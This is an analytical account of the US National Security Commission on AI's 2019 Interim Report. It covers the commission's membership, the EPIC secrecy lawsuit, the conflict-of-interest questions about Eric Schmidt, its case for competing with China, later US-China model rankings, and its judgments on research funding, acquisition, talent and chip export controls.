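# The 2019 Interim Report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

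## The Commission and how the report was written

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission) was a temporary US federal body with 15 members that advised Congress and the president on what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for national security. It worked from March 2019 to October 2021 and sent Congress its *Interim Report* on 4 November 2019. The report's central claim is "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center." The commissioners were thinking chiefly of China, which they called "our most serious strategic competitor".

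### Mandate and members

Congress created the Commission in August 2018 through section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. Section 1051 required the commissioners to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defense. Congress thus took for granted that the United States should advance AI and asked the commissioners how to do it. It also listed nine subjects for review, including ethics and the risks of military use, so the commissioners could raise doubts, though they weren't asked to start from them.

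The Secretary of Defense chose two of the Commission's fifteen members, and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. The chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of six congressional committees each chose one of the other twelve. Federal judge McFadden (2019) described this arrangement in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a later lawsuit against the Commission. Congress funded the work with $10 million from the Defense Department's budget, though the Commission was not part of that department.

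The chairman was Eric Schmidt, who had been chief executive of Google and later executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. His vice chairman, Robert Work, was a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group on privacy and civil liberties that became the Commission's most persistent critic, lists the posts that the members held in December 2019. Four of them had senior jobs at large technology companies:

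- Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle
- Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business
- Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft Research Labs
- Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google's cloud division

Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in startups on behalf of US intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a partner in a venture capital firm. Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, Jose-Marie Griffiths and William Mark came from research institutes and a university. Jason Matheny directed a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and had previously held a senior post in the intelligence community. Katharina McFarland had been the Pentagon's assistant secretary for acquisition. Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, held a fellowship at the Open Society Foundation and came closest of the commissioners to representing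 civil society.

All of them kept their day jobs. The full Commission met every other month and its working groups monthly.

### The sequence of documents

Congress had asked for a first report within 180 days and an interim report by August 2019. Both were late. The first update reached Congress in July 2019 and the Interim Report in November. The Commission was due to close in October 2020, but Congress extended it by a year. *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020) reports that the Commission issued its first set of concrete recommendations in March 2020 and said it would publish more every quarter, because federal budgets and AI were moving too fast to wait for a final volume. The Final Report followed on 1 March 2021, and the Commission dissolved that October. Fortune (2025) describes the Special Competitive Studies Project,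 a nonprofit that Schmidt cofounded in 2021 and still chairs and largely funds, as an outgrowth of the Commission.

The 2019 Interim Report can be confused with "Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations", which the Commission published in October 2020 and which has different contents. The law that extended the Commission's life also required a further interim report by December 2020, according to the second ruling in the lawsuit, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020). Because a quotation from "the NSCAI interim report" could come from either document, the year is needed to tell them apart.

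### Drafting the Interim Report

On 2 August 2019, the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, sent all the commissioners a staff draft called the "beliefs document", according to emails that EPIC (2021) obtained from the Commission. The draft summarized what the Commission had heard in its meetings and from outside experts, and he described it as a strong foundation for the November report. He asked for comments by 1 September.

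Schmidt answered the next morning, and his notes are more mixed than his public reputation on China would suggest. He expected some of the most innovative uses of AI to appear first in China, which had few regulations and a large, forgiving market for startups. But he rejected the draft's suggestion that the United States was not leading in genomics, and he doubted its claim that commercial research was growing at the expense of basic research. He granted that some knowledge gets back to foreign students' home countries, but thought that "the benefits outweigh the losses", since so many of them stay. He also asked for something on semiconductors, where the leading manufacturer was TSMC in Taiwan, and said that he personally thought the country needed a "national disaster plan" in case it lost its overseas chip supply.

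The published report kept the argument for openness. The commissioners wrote that the United States must continue to attract the world's best minds. It is hard to tell whether Schmidt's email influenced that, since the other commissioners were reading the same draft.

NSCAI told Congress in the Interim Report that it was "not yet in a position to make final recommendations". It offered seven principles and 27 preliminary judgments, which it grouped under five "lines of effort", along with some steps that the government could take at once. It did not propose a major reorganization of government or a ranked list of investments with dollar figures. The commissioners left the question of reorganization for later, although section 1051 had specifically asked them how to organize the federal government better.

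### The lawsuit over secrecy

On 11 September 2019 EPIC asked the Commission for its records and for access to its meetings, and sixteen days later it sued. According to EPIC, the Commission had by then held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing any notices, agendas or minutes. EPIC wanted an immediate order to speed up the release of records so that the public could see them before the report came out. Judge Trevor McFadden refused on 16 October because EPIC had not shown that waiting would do irreparable harm. The Interim Report was published less than three weeks later, with the records still unreleased.

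The case was about whether two laws applied. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request the records of a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires bodies that advise the executive branch to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and make their papers available. The government argued that neither law applied.

The Commission's lawyers argued that it was not an "agency" under FOIA. They cited a test from a 1971 case, *Soucie v. David*, under which a body is an agency only if it has "substantial independent authority", and said that the Commission only gave advice. They also argued that treating the Commission as part of the executive branch would raise a separation-of-powers problem, because members of Congress had appointed most of the commissioners, and that the court should read the statute to avoid that problem.

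McFadden rejected this argument on 3 December 2019, mainly because of the plain text of the statutes. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and section 1051 set up the Commission as an "independent establishment" "in the executive branch". A court may adjust its reading of a statute to avoid a constitutional problem only if the wording is ambiguous, and he found that this wording was not. He held that the *Soucie* test protects the president's own staff and close advisers, whereas the government itself had stressed that the president had no control over the Commission. He also noted that Congress had created a commission on cyberspace in the same NDAA and expressly exempted it from FOIA, but had not done so for the AI commission.

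The government then changed its argument, saying that if the Commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so the open-meetings law did not apply to it. Federal law has two definitions of "agency". The older, narrower one requires real power, such as the power to make binding decisions. The broader one, which Congress added to FOIA in 1974, includes bodies without such power. The Commission could not issue binding decisions, and nothing suggested that it could compel testimony, so it met only the broader definition. The earlier cases that kept agencies and advisory committees apart had all concerned the narrower one. On 1 June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia therefore held that both FOIA and the open-meetings law applied to the Commission. But EPIC lost the claims that depended on the narrower definition.

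FACA exempts committees made up wholly of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees, and the government argued as a fallback that the commissioners were in the second group. The judge rejected this argument because Congress had appointed them for the life of a temporary body, so they were not permanent, and because they worked too irregularly to be part-time in the legal sense.

All this came too late for the Interim Report. The full Commission met in private and without public notice on 11 March, 20 May, 11 July and 24 October 2019, and EPIC received its first batch of records, 105 pages, at the end of January 2020. Before approving the Final Report, however, the Commission held a series of public meetings. Some of the secrecy arose because members received classified briefings, which no court would have opened to the public, but that does not explain the missing agendas or why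 the Commission closed every session.

### Schmidt's investments

In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, about press reports that Schmidt had used his seats on the Commission and on a Pentagon advisory board to further his financial interests. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed companies that won federal contracts, some of them while he was chairman. One was Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million on a battlefield data system. Another was Duality Technologies, an encryption company that won a contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, puts that contract at $14.5 million. Schmidt had also invested personally in Beacon, a freight logistics company that uses AI.

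Warren called this "a clear conflict of interest", since the Commission's advice could steer public money to Schmidt and his partners. In *Playing Both Sides*, an article for EPIC, Winters (2022) extends the point to the other executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defense contracts and stood to profit from what the Commission recommended. Winters adds that the Commission withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure. Such forms usually run to no more than a dozen pages, according to EPIC (2021), but the length shows little more than that Schmidt was very rich and had many holdings. The withholding is the stronger complaint, because outsiders could not compare his holdings with the Commission's advice.

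The charge applies less to the Interim Report than to the Final Report. Warren's example of self-interested advice is the 2021 call to raise federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year, and the 2019 text contained no such figures. The criminal statute she cites bars officials from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. General advice to spend more on AI fits those words less easily than a decision on a single contract would. Warren did not accuse Schmidt of a crime in her letter, but asked whether the Pentagon had required him to step aside from anything and whether it had granted him waivers.

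A later investigation, Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published in April 2024, found that Schmidt also had interests in China. In 2019 the foundation that he and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. That September an employee of Schmidt Futures, his private philanthropic venture, asked the Commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet in China "in a personal capacity" to discuss AI. The research director agreed to help. Schmidt flew there on 19 November, two weeks after the Interim Report came out. Federal ethics rules forbid officials to use government staff for private purposes, so the request looks improper, although the emails do not show what help the staff gave. The trip does not make him a hypocrite, because by a Chinese university's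 account he told a former deputy foreign minister that America should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, which is close to the position in the report he had just signed.

The best point in Schmidt's favor is that he had disclosed the Beacon investment to the government, as Warren herself acknowledges, though there was no public disclosure. When the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment on the Chinese investment and the trip, the Special Competitive Studies Project declined and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

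### Whom the Commission consulted

The Commission published an appendix of the organizations it had consulted, and the commissioners wrote that they had visited technology companies, non-profit groups and universities across the country and had spoken with allied embassies. This is some evidence against the idea that a few executives wrote policy for their own industry. It does less to answer the concern about secrecy, because the Commission chose whom to consult. In August 2019 the beliefs document went to outside experts and to a circle that Bajraktari called "Friends of the Commission". EPIC had first asked for papers in February and had still received none.

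A list of names does not show whose advice influenced the report. The records that EPIC eventually received show that the Commission knew of EPIC's proposals to remove bias from algorithms and make them transparent and accountable. By EPIC's reading, the Interim Report endorsed none of these proposals and sharply criticized the European Union's data protection law in a footnote.

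## The argument that AI is central to competition with China

The commissioners' case for urgency starts from economics. They described AI as a general-purpose technology, one that changes many parts of an economy at once, and compared themselves to Americans in the late 19th century guessing how electricity would change war and society. From there, they argued that the United States had to lead in AI and put it to military use quickly. Some steps in this argument have good evidence behind them, but others have none.

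### The steps of the argument

The commissioners thought "dual use", the usual label for technology with both military and civilian uses, was too simple for AI. The facial recognition software that tags friends in photos can also help a government repress its citizens. Examples like this make it plausible that AI is a general-purpose technology, and few people would dispute that today. In 2019 the claim was still partly a forecast, and NSCAI conceded that national security uses mostly lay in "the realm of theory and possibility".

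The commissioners then wrote that the nation with the most productive economy would be best placed to lead the world, and that its productivity would increasingly depend on AI. They cited no source for this, although the report has more than 200 endnotes. The inference is also incomplete, because a country can invent a general-purpose technology and be slow to use it. The commissioners partly recognized this, since their main complaint about the US government was that it was failing to turn national strengths in AI into security advantages.

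NSCAI wrote that "some believe" AI will bring an era of "algorithmic warfare". It then predicted, without hedging, that speed and accuracy will matter more than the size of a force or the range of its weapons, and that the advantage will go to whoever has better data, connectivity, computing power, algorithms and system security. The endnote cites the 2017 memo that set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in video with AI. The memo shows that the Pentagon had adopted the phrase, but it isn't evidence that wars will be fought this way.

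The claim about China's aims is much better supported. An endnote quotes the Chinese government's 2017 plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The commissioners added that this goal was part of a broader strategy to challenge America's military and economic position in Asia and beyond, an interpretation that goes further than the text they quoted.

The commissioners also believed that current trends favored China, so they concluded that American leadership and rapid adoption were security priorities. Without leadership, they wrote, the armed forces would have to use inferior systems or buy better ones "from China or elsewhere". But they had also observed that the algorithms behind AI applications were publicly available and that the tools were spreading ever faster. If a technology spreads that easily, a country loses less by coming second than the commissioners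 assumed.

### Seven principles and two futures

NSCAI hoped to build a national consensus around seven principles:

- Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
- The government must urgently adopt AI for defense and security.
- Company leaders and officials share responsibility for the country's security.
- People are still essential, so the country should train its own experts and keep attracting foreign ones.
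- Measures to protect technology must preserve free inquiry.
- Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
- American AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

The first two principles restate the argument's conclusion, so anyone who doubted the argument had no reason to join the consensus. The principle on free inquiry has more content because it commits the commissioners to restrictions that are "narrowly tailored" and tied to specific threats.

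The commissioners also described two possible futures. In the one they hoped for, AI lengthens lives, takes over dangerous and monotonous work, helps to diagnose disease and forecast disasters, and leaves privacy and individual rights intact. They wanted to avoid a future in which AI strengthens authoritarian governments, destroys trust within and between societies, and reaches the battlefield without proper testing. They cited China's surveillance and Russia's armed robots in Syria as early signs of this second future.

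These are statements of values. The commissioners gave neither future a probability and described no chain of events that would lead to either, so nobody could have used them to tell which future was becoming more likely. The futures also do not divide neatly by country. NSCAI noted that at least 74 countries besides China used AI for surveillance, including many liberal democracies.

The weakest claim in this passage concerns social credit. The commissioners wrote that China "aspires to create" systems that blacklist people according to whom they communicate with, where they travel, what they buy and how they use their phones. Endnote 23 cites four articles in support, but their titles suggest otherwise. They include Jamie Horsley's *China's Orwellian Social Credit Score Isn't Real* in Foreign Policy and Louise Matsakis's *How the West Got China's Social Credit System Wrong* in WIRED. The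 commissioners may have chosen "aspires" as a concession to these writers, but they did not tell readers about the dispute. The next endnote, on Xinjiang, is far stronger. It quotes Human Rights Watch's finding that the authorities there forcibly collected voice samples and DNA and used AI to profile and track everyone.

### The trendlines and their outcomes

NSCAI listed five "trendlines of concern": research, commercial competition, China's fusion of civilian and military technology, military modernization, and talent. It gave dated forecasts only for the research trend.

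The Interim Report stated that China's total spending on research and development had grown 30-fold between 1991 and 2015, or about 15% a year, and would overtake that of the United States within ten years. Both numbers came from a trade magazine's 2018 forecast and covered every field of research, so they bear only loosely on AI. The ten years end in 2028 if counted from the magazine's forecast and in 2029 if counted from the Interim Report, so the forecast cannot yet have failed. The commissioners had much poorer data on AI spending. They reported in an endnote that some estimates of China's public investment in AI ran to tens of billions of dollars and others to a few billion.

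In March 2019, Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI predicted that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10% of papers in 2020 and in the most-cited 1% by 2025. Associated Press reporters wrote in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that the United States had outpaced China for years in areas including research and citations, but that China was catching up fast. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast for 2020. However, it doesn't settle either forecast, because it is a one-line summary and a country can lead in citations overall while trailing in the top 1%.

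In commerce, the commissioners worried about a "national team" of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime, whose reach and sophistication might soon surpass those of American companies. They were right to expect strong Chinese competitors, but most of the competition came from other firms. Of the four Chinese developers that ABC News singled out in September 2026 (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), only Alibaba had been on the commissioners' list.

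### Where the leading models stand

Large language models barely figure in the Interim Report, but they have become the usual measure of the competition with China, and the rankings swung widely in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, prompting headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, but by September it had fallen to ninth. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance between American and Chinese models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

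Two months later, in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) asked why American models had pulled ahead again. 祁 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the latest Artificial Analysis index, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

Part of that fall came from a change in the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis added more real software engineering, scientific tasks and unpublished questions to its index. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. 祁 considers the new index the better guide because what matters now is whether a model can work alone on hard problems for a long time. Security testing also suggests that Kimi is behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers its ability to exploit software flaws. The US government's Center for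 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cautioned that its estimate of Kimi's cyber skills rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Estimates of the lag in months are steadier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the leading American models. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures 祁 cites, finds that Chinese models have lagged by about seven months on average and at times by only about four. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for openly released models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The commissioners had feared that the United States could lose its place as the main base for AI within a decade, but seven years later it still leads, though by well under a year.

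A ranking of the best models may miss part of the contest, though. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America has bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. The commissioners' economic argument overlooked this gap between inventing a technology and using it.

### The hedges and the headlines

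The report lists American strengths alongside the worrying trends. NSCAI noted that around 80 percent of foreign students who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed there, and that the country had three-quarters of the world's top 100 AI startups. The American advantage was larger still when each side's allies were counted.

The commissioners also doubted that China's stock of data gave it a general advantage. They reasoned that knowing the habits of Chinese consumers helps a company sell to them, and that better algorithms and synthetic data would make volume less important. Their view has held up well. According to 祁, the most valuable training data now includes records of a strong model working through a complex task, and Chinese labs have had reason to seek such records from American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot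 and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies have not publicly confirmed all the details.

That episode is a new form of what NSCAI called "entanglement". In 2019 the term mainly described ties through people and money. American universities had trained many of China's best AI researchers, investors in each country funded startups in the other, and probably about 9 percent of a leading AI conference's authors from US institutions were Chinese nationals. Espionage was also part of it. More than 90 percent of the Justice Department's state-linked economic espionage cases from 2011 to 2018 involved China. The commissioners wanted defenses against theft, but they rejected a binary choice between cooperation and separation. They warned that cutting China off could speed up its own development and deprive Americans of talent, markets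 and research.

Little of this reached the headlines. Gizmodo wrote that the United States risked "falling too far behind China and Russia in the AI arms race". CNAS, a Washington think tank, subtitled its largely approving commentary *Artificial Intel* (2019) "Time Is Not On America's Side".

The commissioners were partly to blame. At the launch conference, Schmidt said "the game is set… and we have to win", and Senator Chuck Schumer said that Americans would "rue the day" if they fell behind. But Schmidt also said there that it would be smart to work with competitors on safety. Two days earlier, he had given a more careful account, reported in FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*. He said that China led in facial recognition surveillance and financial technology and might adopt some technologies faster, but that invention remained in the West.

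### General intelligence set aside

NSCAI devoted a single paragraph to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do all the intellectual tasks people can. Machines were still far worse than people at common sense and at applying lessons from one task to another, and experts disagreed about when AGI might arrive. The commissioners therefore concentrated on "narrow" systems that already existed. This was a sensible choice for a body advising the Pentagon in 2019, and it kept them away from speculation.

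It also excluded the case in which a lead would matter most. If AI can do much of AI research, a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, and a small lead may grow. 祁 argues that this has begun to happen. He cites a November 2026 estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because the company uses AI so heavily in its own research. The estimate is uncertain, and there is not yet enough evidence that the effect has widened the gap between the two countries. If it does, a seven-month lead could matter much more than it would in the world of freely spreading algorithms that the commissioners described.

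The same omission made the dangers look smaller. The commissioners briefly acknowledged that AI might produce "existentially threatening" outcomes and suggested discussing loss of control with rivals, but neither point affected their case for moving quickly.

### The dispute over race framing

The Interim Report's main text refers to "competition", though an endnote mentions "the current state of the race". Critics object to race framing, which describes AI development chiefly as a contest between nations that one side wins, because it may help bring about such a contest. If the United States speeds up in response to China, China has a reason to do the same. NSCAI argued that the United States must examine AI "through a military lens" because of its competitors' choices, and Chinese planners could make the same argument about the United States.

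Describing AI competition as a race also gives developers a reason to test less, since testing takes time and a race rewards whoever finishes first. The framing suits technology companies, which can use it to present public money and light regulation as matters of national survival. The Interim Report, which executives of such companies helped to write, credits "low regulation" with helping to create America's lead in startups. A commissioner's stake in a conclusion is a reason to want better evidence than the commissioners gave for some steps in their argument, though it doesn't make the conclusion false.

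The commissioners' best reply is that the competition already existed. China published its AI plan in 2017, two years before the Interim Report, and was already drawing private companies into military work. American restraint would not have undone either. The commissioners also proposed talks with China and Russia on AI safety and nuclear stability, which suggests that they were not thinking only of winning. Much of what they wanted, such as more basic research and more computer science teachers, would have been worthwhile even without a rival.

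This answers the charge that the commission invented the race, but does less to show that it wasn't speeding the race up. Robert Work, the vice chairman, told reporters that "we tried not to have a scorecard", according to FedScoop, but added that the aim was to let America "win the competition, regardless of who the competitor is". Without a scorecard, nobody can tell when the country has won or when it could safely slow down.

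### Speed against safety

One threat NSCAI listed was that "some nations or actors" would lower their standards and adopt AI systems before they were ready. The commissioners warned that AI was brittle in unfamiliar conditions and that several systems reacting to one another could produce catastrophic results. Yet one of their 27 judgments reads "Rapidly fielding AI is an operational necessity", and under it they wrote that technical hurdles must not "serve as excuses for inaction". They also wrote that authoritarian governments might gain an advantage from their willingness to field systems quickly and without the same safeguards.

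The commissioners acknowledged this tension. The judgment also calls for investment in "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure" systems, and the commissioners argued that early use can improve safety because AI software needs repeated testing with feedback from users. In a technical appendix, they added that the science of testing must keep pace with new applications. The delays they objected to were also mostly bureaucratic. A program that took two weeks to write might wait more than a year for permission to use the data and run on a military network.

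But if paperwork caused nearly all the delays, as officials had told the commissioners, hardly anyone was using technical hurdles as an excuse. Technical hurdles in AI are also often safety problems. NSCAI explained in the same appendix that small changes to a neural network's input can cause unexpected errors, that traditional software checks are not sufficient for such systems, and that researchers were still working out how to test them. An officer who held back a system for those reasons would have been following the science as the commissioners described it.

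The critics' concern about haste is justified, though the commissioners never proposed skipping testing. They wrote that they feared debate would "paralyze AI development" and that inaction raised as many ethical problems as deployment, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait. They agreed that AI systems should meet thresholds before deployment, but they didn't propose any or say who would have the authority to stop a system that fell short.

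## What the 27 judgments advised

Most of NSCAI's 27 judgments are practical and concern budgets, hiring rules, approvals and trade controls. Five are about research, seven about government use of AI, seven about talent, four about protecting American advantages and four about international cooperation. Some recommend actions for officials, while others only describe problems.

### Research

The commissioners thought that federal funding had fallen behind AI's promise and rivals' spending, and they called for investments "multiple times greater than current levels". For fiscal year 2020, the White House had requested $973 million for AI research outside defense. That figure excludes large sums, such as the $2 billion DARPA was putting into a single AI campaign over five years.

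The report's best evidence of a funding shortfall came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which manages 85 percent of federal funding for academic computer science. In 2018 the NSF spent $165 million on core AI research. It had no money for another $185 million of proposals that its reviewers had rated "competitive" or "highly competitive", which would have more than doubled its spending. The unfunded share was larger in 2017, when the NSF funded $122 million of proposals and left $174 million unfunded. The NSF supplied these numbers and stood to gain from them, but the ratings came from its normal peer review.

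This is a good case for doubling one agency's AI budget, but not for the whole government spending several times more, for which NSCAI offered no calculation. The commissioners also compared a 12.7 percent rise in federal computer science funding over five years with a 118 percent rise in tenure-track positions. But the second figure comes from an analysis of advertised faculty searches. The number of advertisements can rise because universities fail to fill their posts, a problem the commissioners complained about elsewhere.

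Others named specific sums. At the Commission's conference that week, Senator Schumer proposed $100 billion for research and education, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Policymakers Stress Urgent Need for U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019). In a policy blueprint that December, CNAS (2019) called for raising government funding of AI research to $25 billion a year. "Multiple times greater" could have meant either of these amounts or a much smaller one.

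The other research judgments were about how to spend the money. The commissioners cited a study that counted 180 AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, including 40 in 2018. To keep professors in universities, NSCAI considered mid-career awards and grants that support a scientist for years instead of funding a single short project, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does in biomedicine. It also wanted regional research hubs and more work on problems that companies have little reason to solve, such as learning from very few examples or running AI where communications keep failing.

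The most specific complaint was about the research centers that the Pentagon funds but doesn't run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Congress caps their funding and staff, and the Government Accountability Office had found that the cap "significantly constrains" the Pentagon's use of them. When officials hit the cap, they had to postpone work until later years.

### Government use

Brendan McCord, one of the Commission's advisers, had estimated that the Pentagon had more than 600 active AI projects. Few of them grew into established programs with their own budgets, which the commissioners blamed on bureaucracy and weak direction from senior leaders.

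The program that takes two weeks to write and more than a year to approve was their illustration. Its delays come in three stages:

- The team needs more than six months to get approval to share the necessary data.
- It needs another six months to a year for approval to run the application on an existing platform or network.
- It then waits several more months to receive software updates.

The first two stages alone take at least a year and perhaps eighteen months. The last delay may do the most harm, because it could also hold up each later correction to the software.

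NSCAI based this hypothetical example on conversations with officials and did not name a program. The example fits awkwardly under the judgment it supports, which calls for "a different approach to acquisition", because the first two waits are for permission to use data and to connect to a network. Faster purchasing would not shorten either wait unless the rules on data and network security also changed.

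In an appendix, the commissioners also used four imaginary companies to describe problems with purchasing. A startup usually needs a customer who will pay within twelve months, but a Pentagon contract commonly takes two years. One of the imaginary companies avoids this delay by winning a $750,000 pilot contract within 60 days under a special authority. It delivers a working prototype in a year, but program managers can't buy it because they plan their budgets years ahead and have no money left.

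CSET, the Georgetown think tank that commissioner Jason Matheny directed, reviewed the advice soon after publication and agreed that changing acquisition was hard but worth attempting. It also suggested cutting the requirements for small contracts so that the Pentagon could take more risks, which NSCAI had not proposed. CSET modeled this idea on the "regulatory sandbox", in which financial regulators let firms try new products under lighter rules.

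Two other judgments dealt with infrastructure and administration. The Pentagon collects enormous amounts of data from sensors around the world, but much of it is unlabeled, sits on separate networks or belongs to contractors, and the services discard still more. NSCAI called the infrastructure "severely underdeveloped" and asked for significant investment without giving an amount. It also told agencies to buy ordinary commercial AI for personnel, finance, contracting and logistics. That is probably the easiest of the seven to follow, since the products already existed and a mistake in an expense system does not endanger lives.

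This group also includes the judgment on rapid fielding and a general assertion that AI can help with security missions "if we let it". Nearly all the examples are military or intelligence tasks, such as using an unmanned vessel to hunt submarines for months. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, later joined other groups in urging the Commission to treat pandemics and other non-traditional threats as part of its main work.

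### Talent

According to NSCAI, the Pentagon and other parts of government had a severe shortage of people who understood AI. The evidence came mostly from more than 50 interviews between May and August 2019. The commissioners admitted in an endnote that they could not count the federal employees who work on AI, because job titles don't show who they are.

NSCAI argued that the government needed many people who could use AI sensibly and a much smaller number who could build it. Its workforce model has seven types of worker. AI experts have the equivalent of a PhD, and developers have roughly an associate or bachelor's degree. The rest include specialists who install and maintain systems, officers who decide when to use them, lawyers and contracting staff, and ordinary users such as an F-35 pilot. NSCAI wanted all of these workers to be trained in ethics.

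This approach has the advantage of being cheap. The armed forces can teach a contracting officer enough to negotiate data rights, whereas they can't match private salaries that are often several times higher than theirs. NSCAI proposed four steps for finding and rewarding skills that the government already had:

- record the civilian jobs and skills of military reservists
- pay bonuses to employees who complete AI courses
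- add computational thinking to the military's entrance test
- treat coding like a foreign language, with proficiency tests and extra pay

The Air Force was already working on the coding scheme and exploring an aptitude test for programmers. The commissioners also concluded that agencies had "the vast majority" of the legal powers they needed to hire experts but did not use these powers, often because cautious personnel offices relied on vague job descriptions. One intelligence agency took on more than 400 interns a year, and 80 percent of those offered jobs accepted. An official there said the agency would double the number if it had the money.

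The last two judgments concerned issues outside government. The first was that American universities could not keep up with demand for computer science, where the number of majors was growing ten times as fast as the tenure-track faculty. NSCAI promised to study the problem but did not yet offer a remedy. The second was that the United States depended on foreign talent. The commissioners cited a CSET study that found most workers in AI-related jobs and most graduate students in the field came from abroad. They wanted the country to expand "high-skilled immigration opportunities" but did not name a visa category or set a target.

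Schmidt put it more bluntly at the launch, telling reporters, "We are dependent on Chinese researchers and Chinese graduate students." Federal Times' *5 concerns the US must tackle to compete in AI* reported the remark and noted that the call for freer movement of people seemed out of line with the Trump administration's immigration policy. CSET's reviewer thought the judgment was correct but nearly useless for the time being. "Everybody knows this," the reviewer wrote, but the subject always got caught up in the wider fight over immigration.

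Even a generous visa policy would have done little for the Pentagon directly, because many national security jobs require citizenship and a clearance, as the commissioners acknowledged in an endnote. The government would therefore have to draw on most foreign experts through partnerships with companies and universities.

### Protecting American advantages

In the most consequential of its 27 judgments, NSCAI advised the government to keep using export controls to protect AI hardware, "in particular" semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

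Software was a poor target for export controls because so much of the code behind AI was already public. The Commerce Department was then considering controls on technologies such as computer vision and speech recognition. The commissioners doubted that the usual method, a list of restricted items, would suit a technology with so many uses. They suggested that officials look more closely at who was buying a product and why, but conceded that this would take more staff.

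Hardware is easier to control than algorithms because it can't be downloaded. Advanced AI needs advanced chips, and a country that wants to make its own must first obtain extremely complicated equipment from a handful of suppliers. About 90 percent of that equipment industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so these three friendly governments could slow a rival's chip production by limiting sales.

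The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all had to take part, however. If only Washington restricted sales, Chinese buyers could turn to Japanese or Dutch suppliers, American firms would lose the revenue, and some research would move abroad. NSCAI concluded that controls by one country would "not measurably impact adversaries' ability to procure equipment". A month later, the CSET brief *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) added that photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, were a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips, and that only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones.

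The reasoning is strong, but the commissioners left out the risk that withholding hardware could speed up China's own development, which they had raised in their discussion of entanglement. Under this judgment they considered only the harm to American companies and suggested more research money to offset it. China was already trying to replace foreign suppliers. Its national chip fund had raised about $22 billion in 2014 and reportedly another $29 billion by July 2019. American firms still held more than 95 percent of the Chinese market for the main kinds of AI chip, which suggests that substitution was hard and that the United States could lose a lot of business if China succeeded.

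Specialists mostly agreed with the advice. CSET's review endorsed multilateral controls aimed at "choke points", and CNAS also wanted restrictions on AI hardware. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* lists NSCAI, CSET and CNAS as supporters of controls on chipmaking equipment. The three bodies were not independent of each other, though, since Matheny ran CSET while he sat on the Commission, and the Commission's advisers included Elsa Kania and Susanna Blume, who both wrote for CNAS.

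NSCAI also wanted closer review of Chinese investment in American AI companies, which it said had risen from $1.5 million in 2010 to $514.6 million in 2017. It noted only in an endnote that Chinese investment in the United States as a whole had fallen sharply since then, so the main text alone gives the impression that large sums were still coming in. In another judgment, NSCAI asked the government to secure its supply of trusted chips, because those available to the Pentagon were several generations behind commercial ones.

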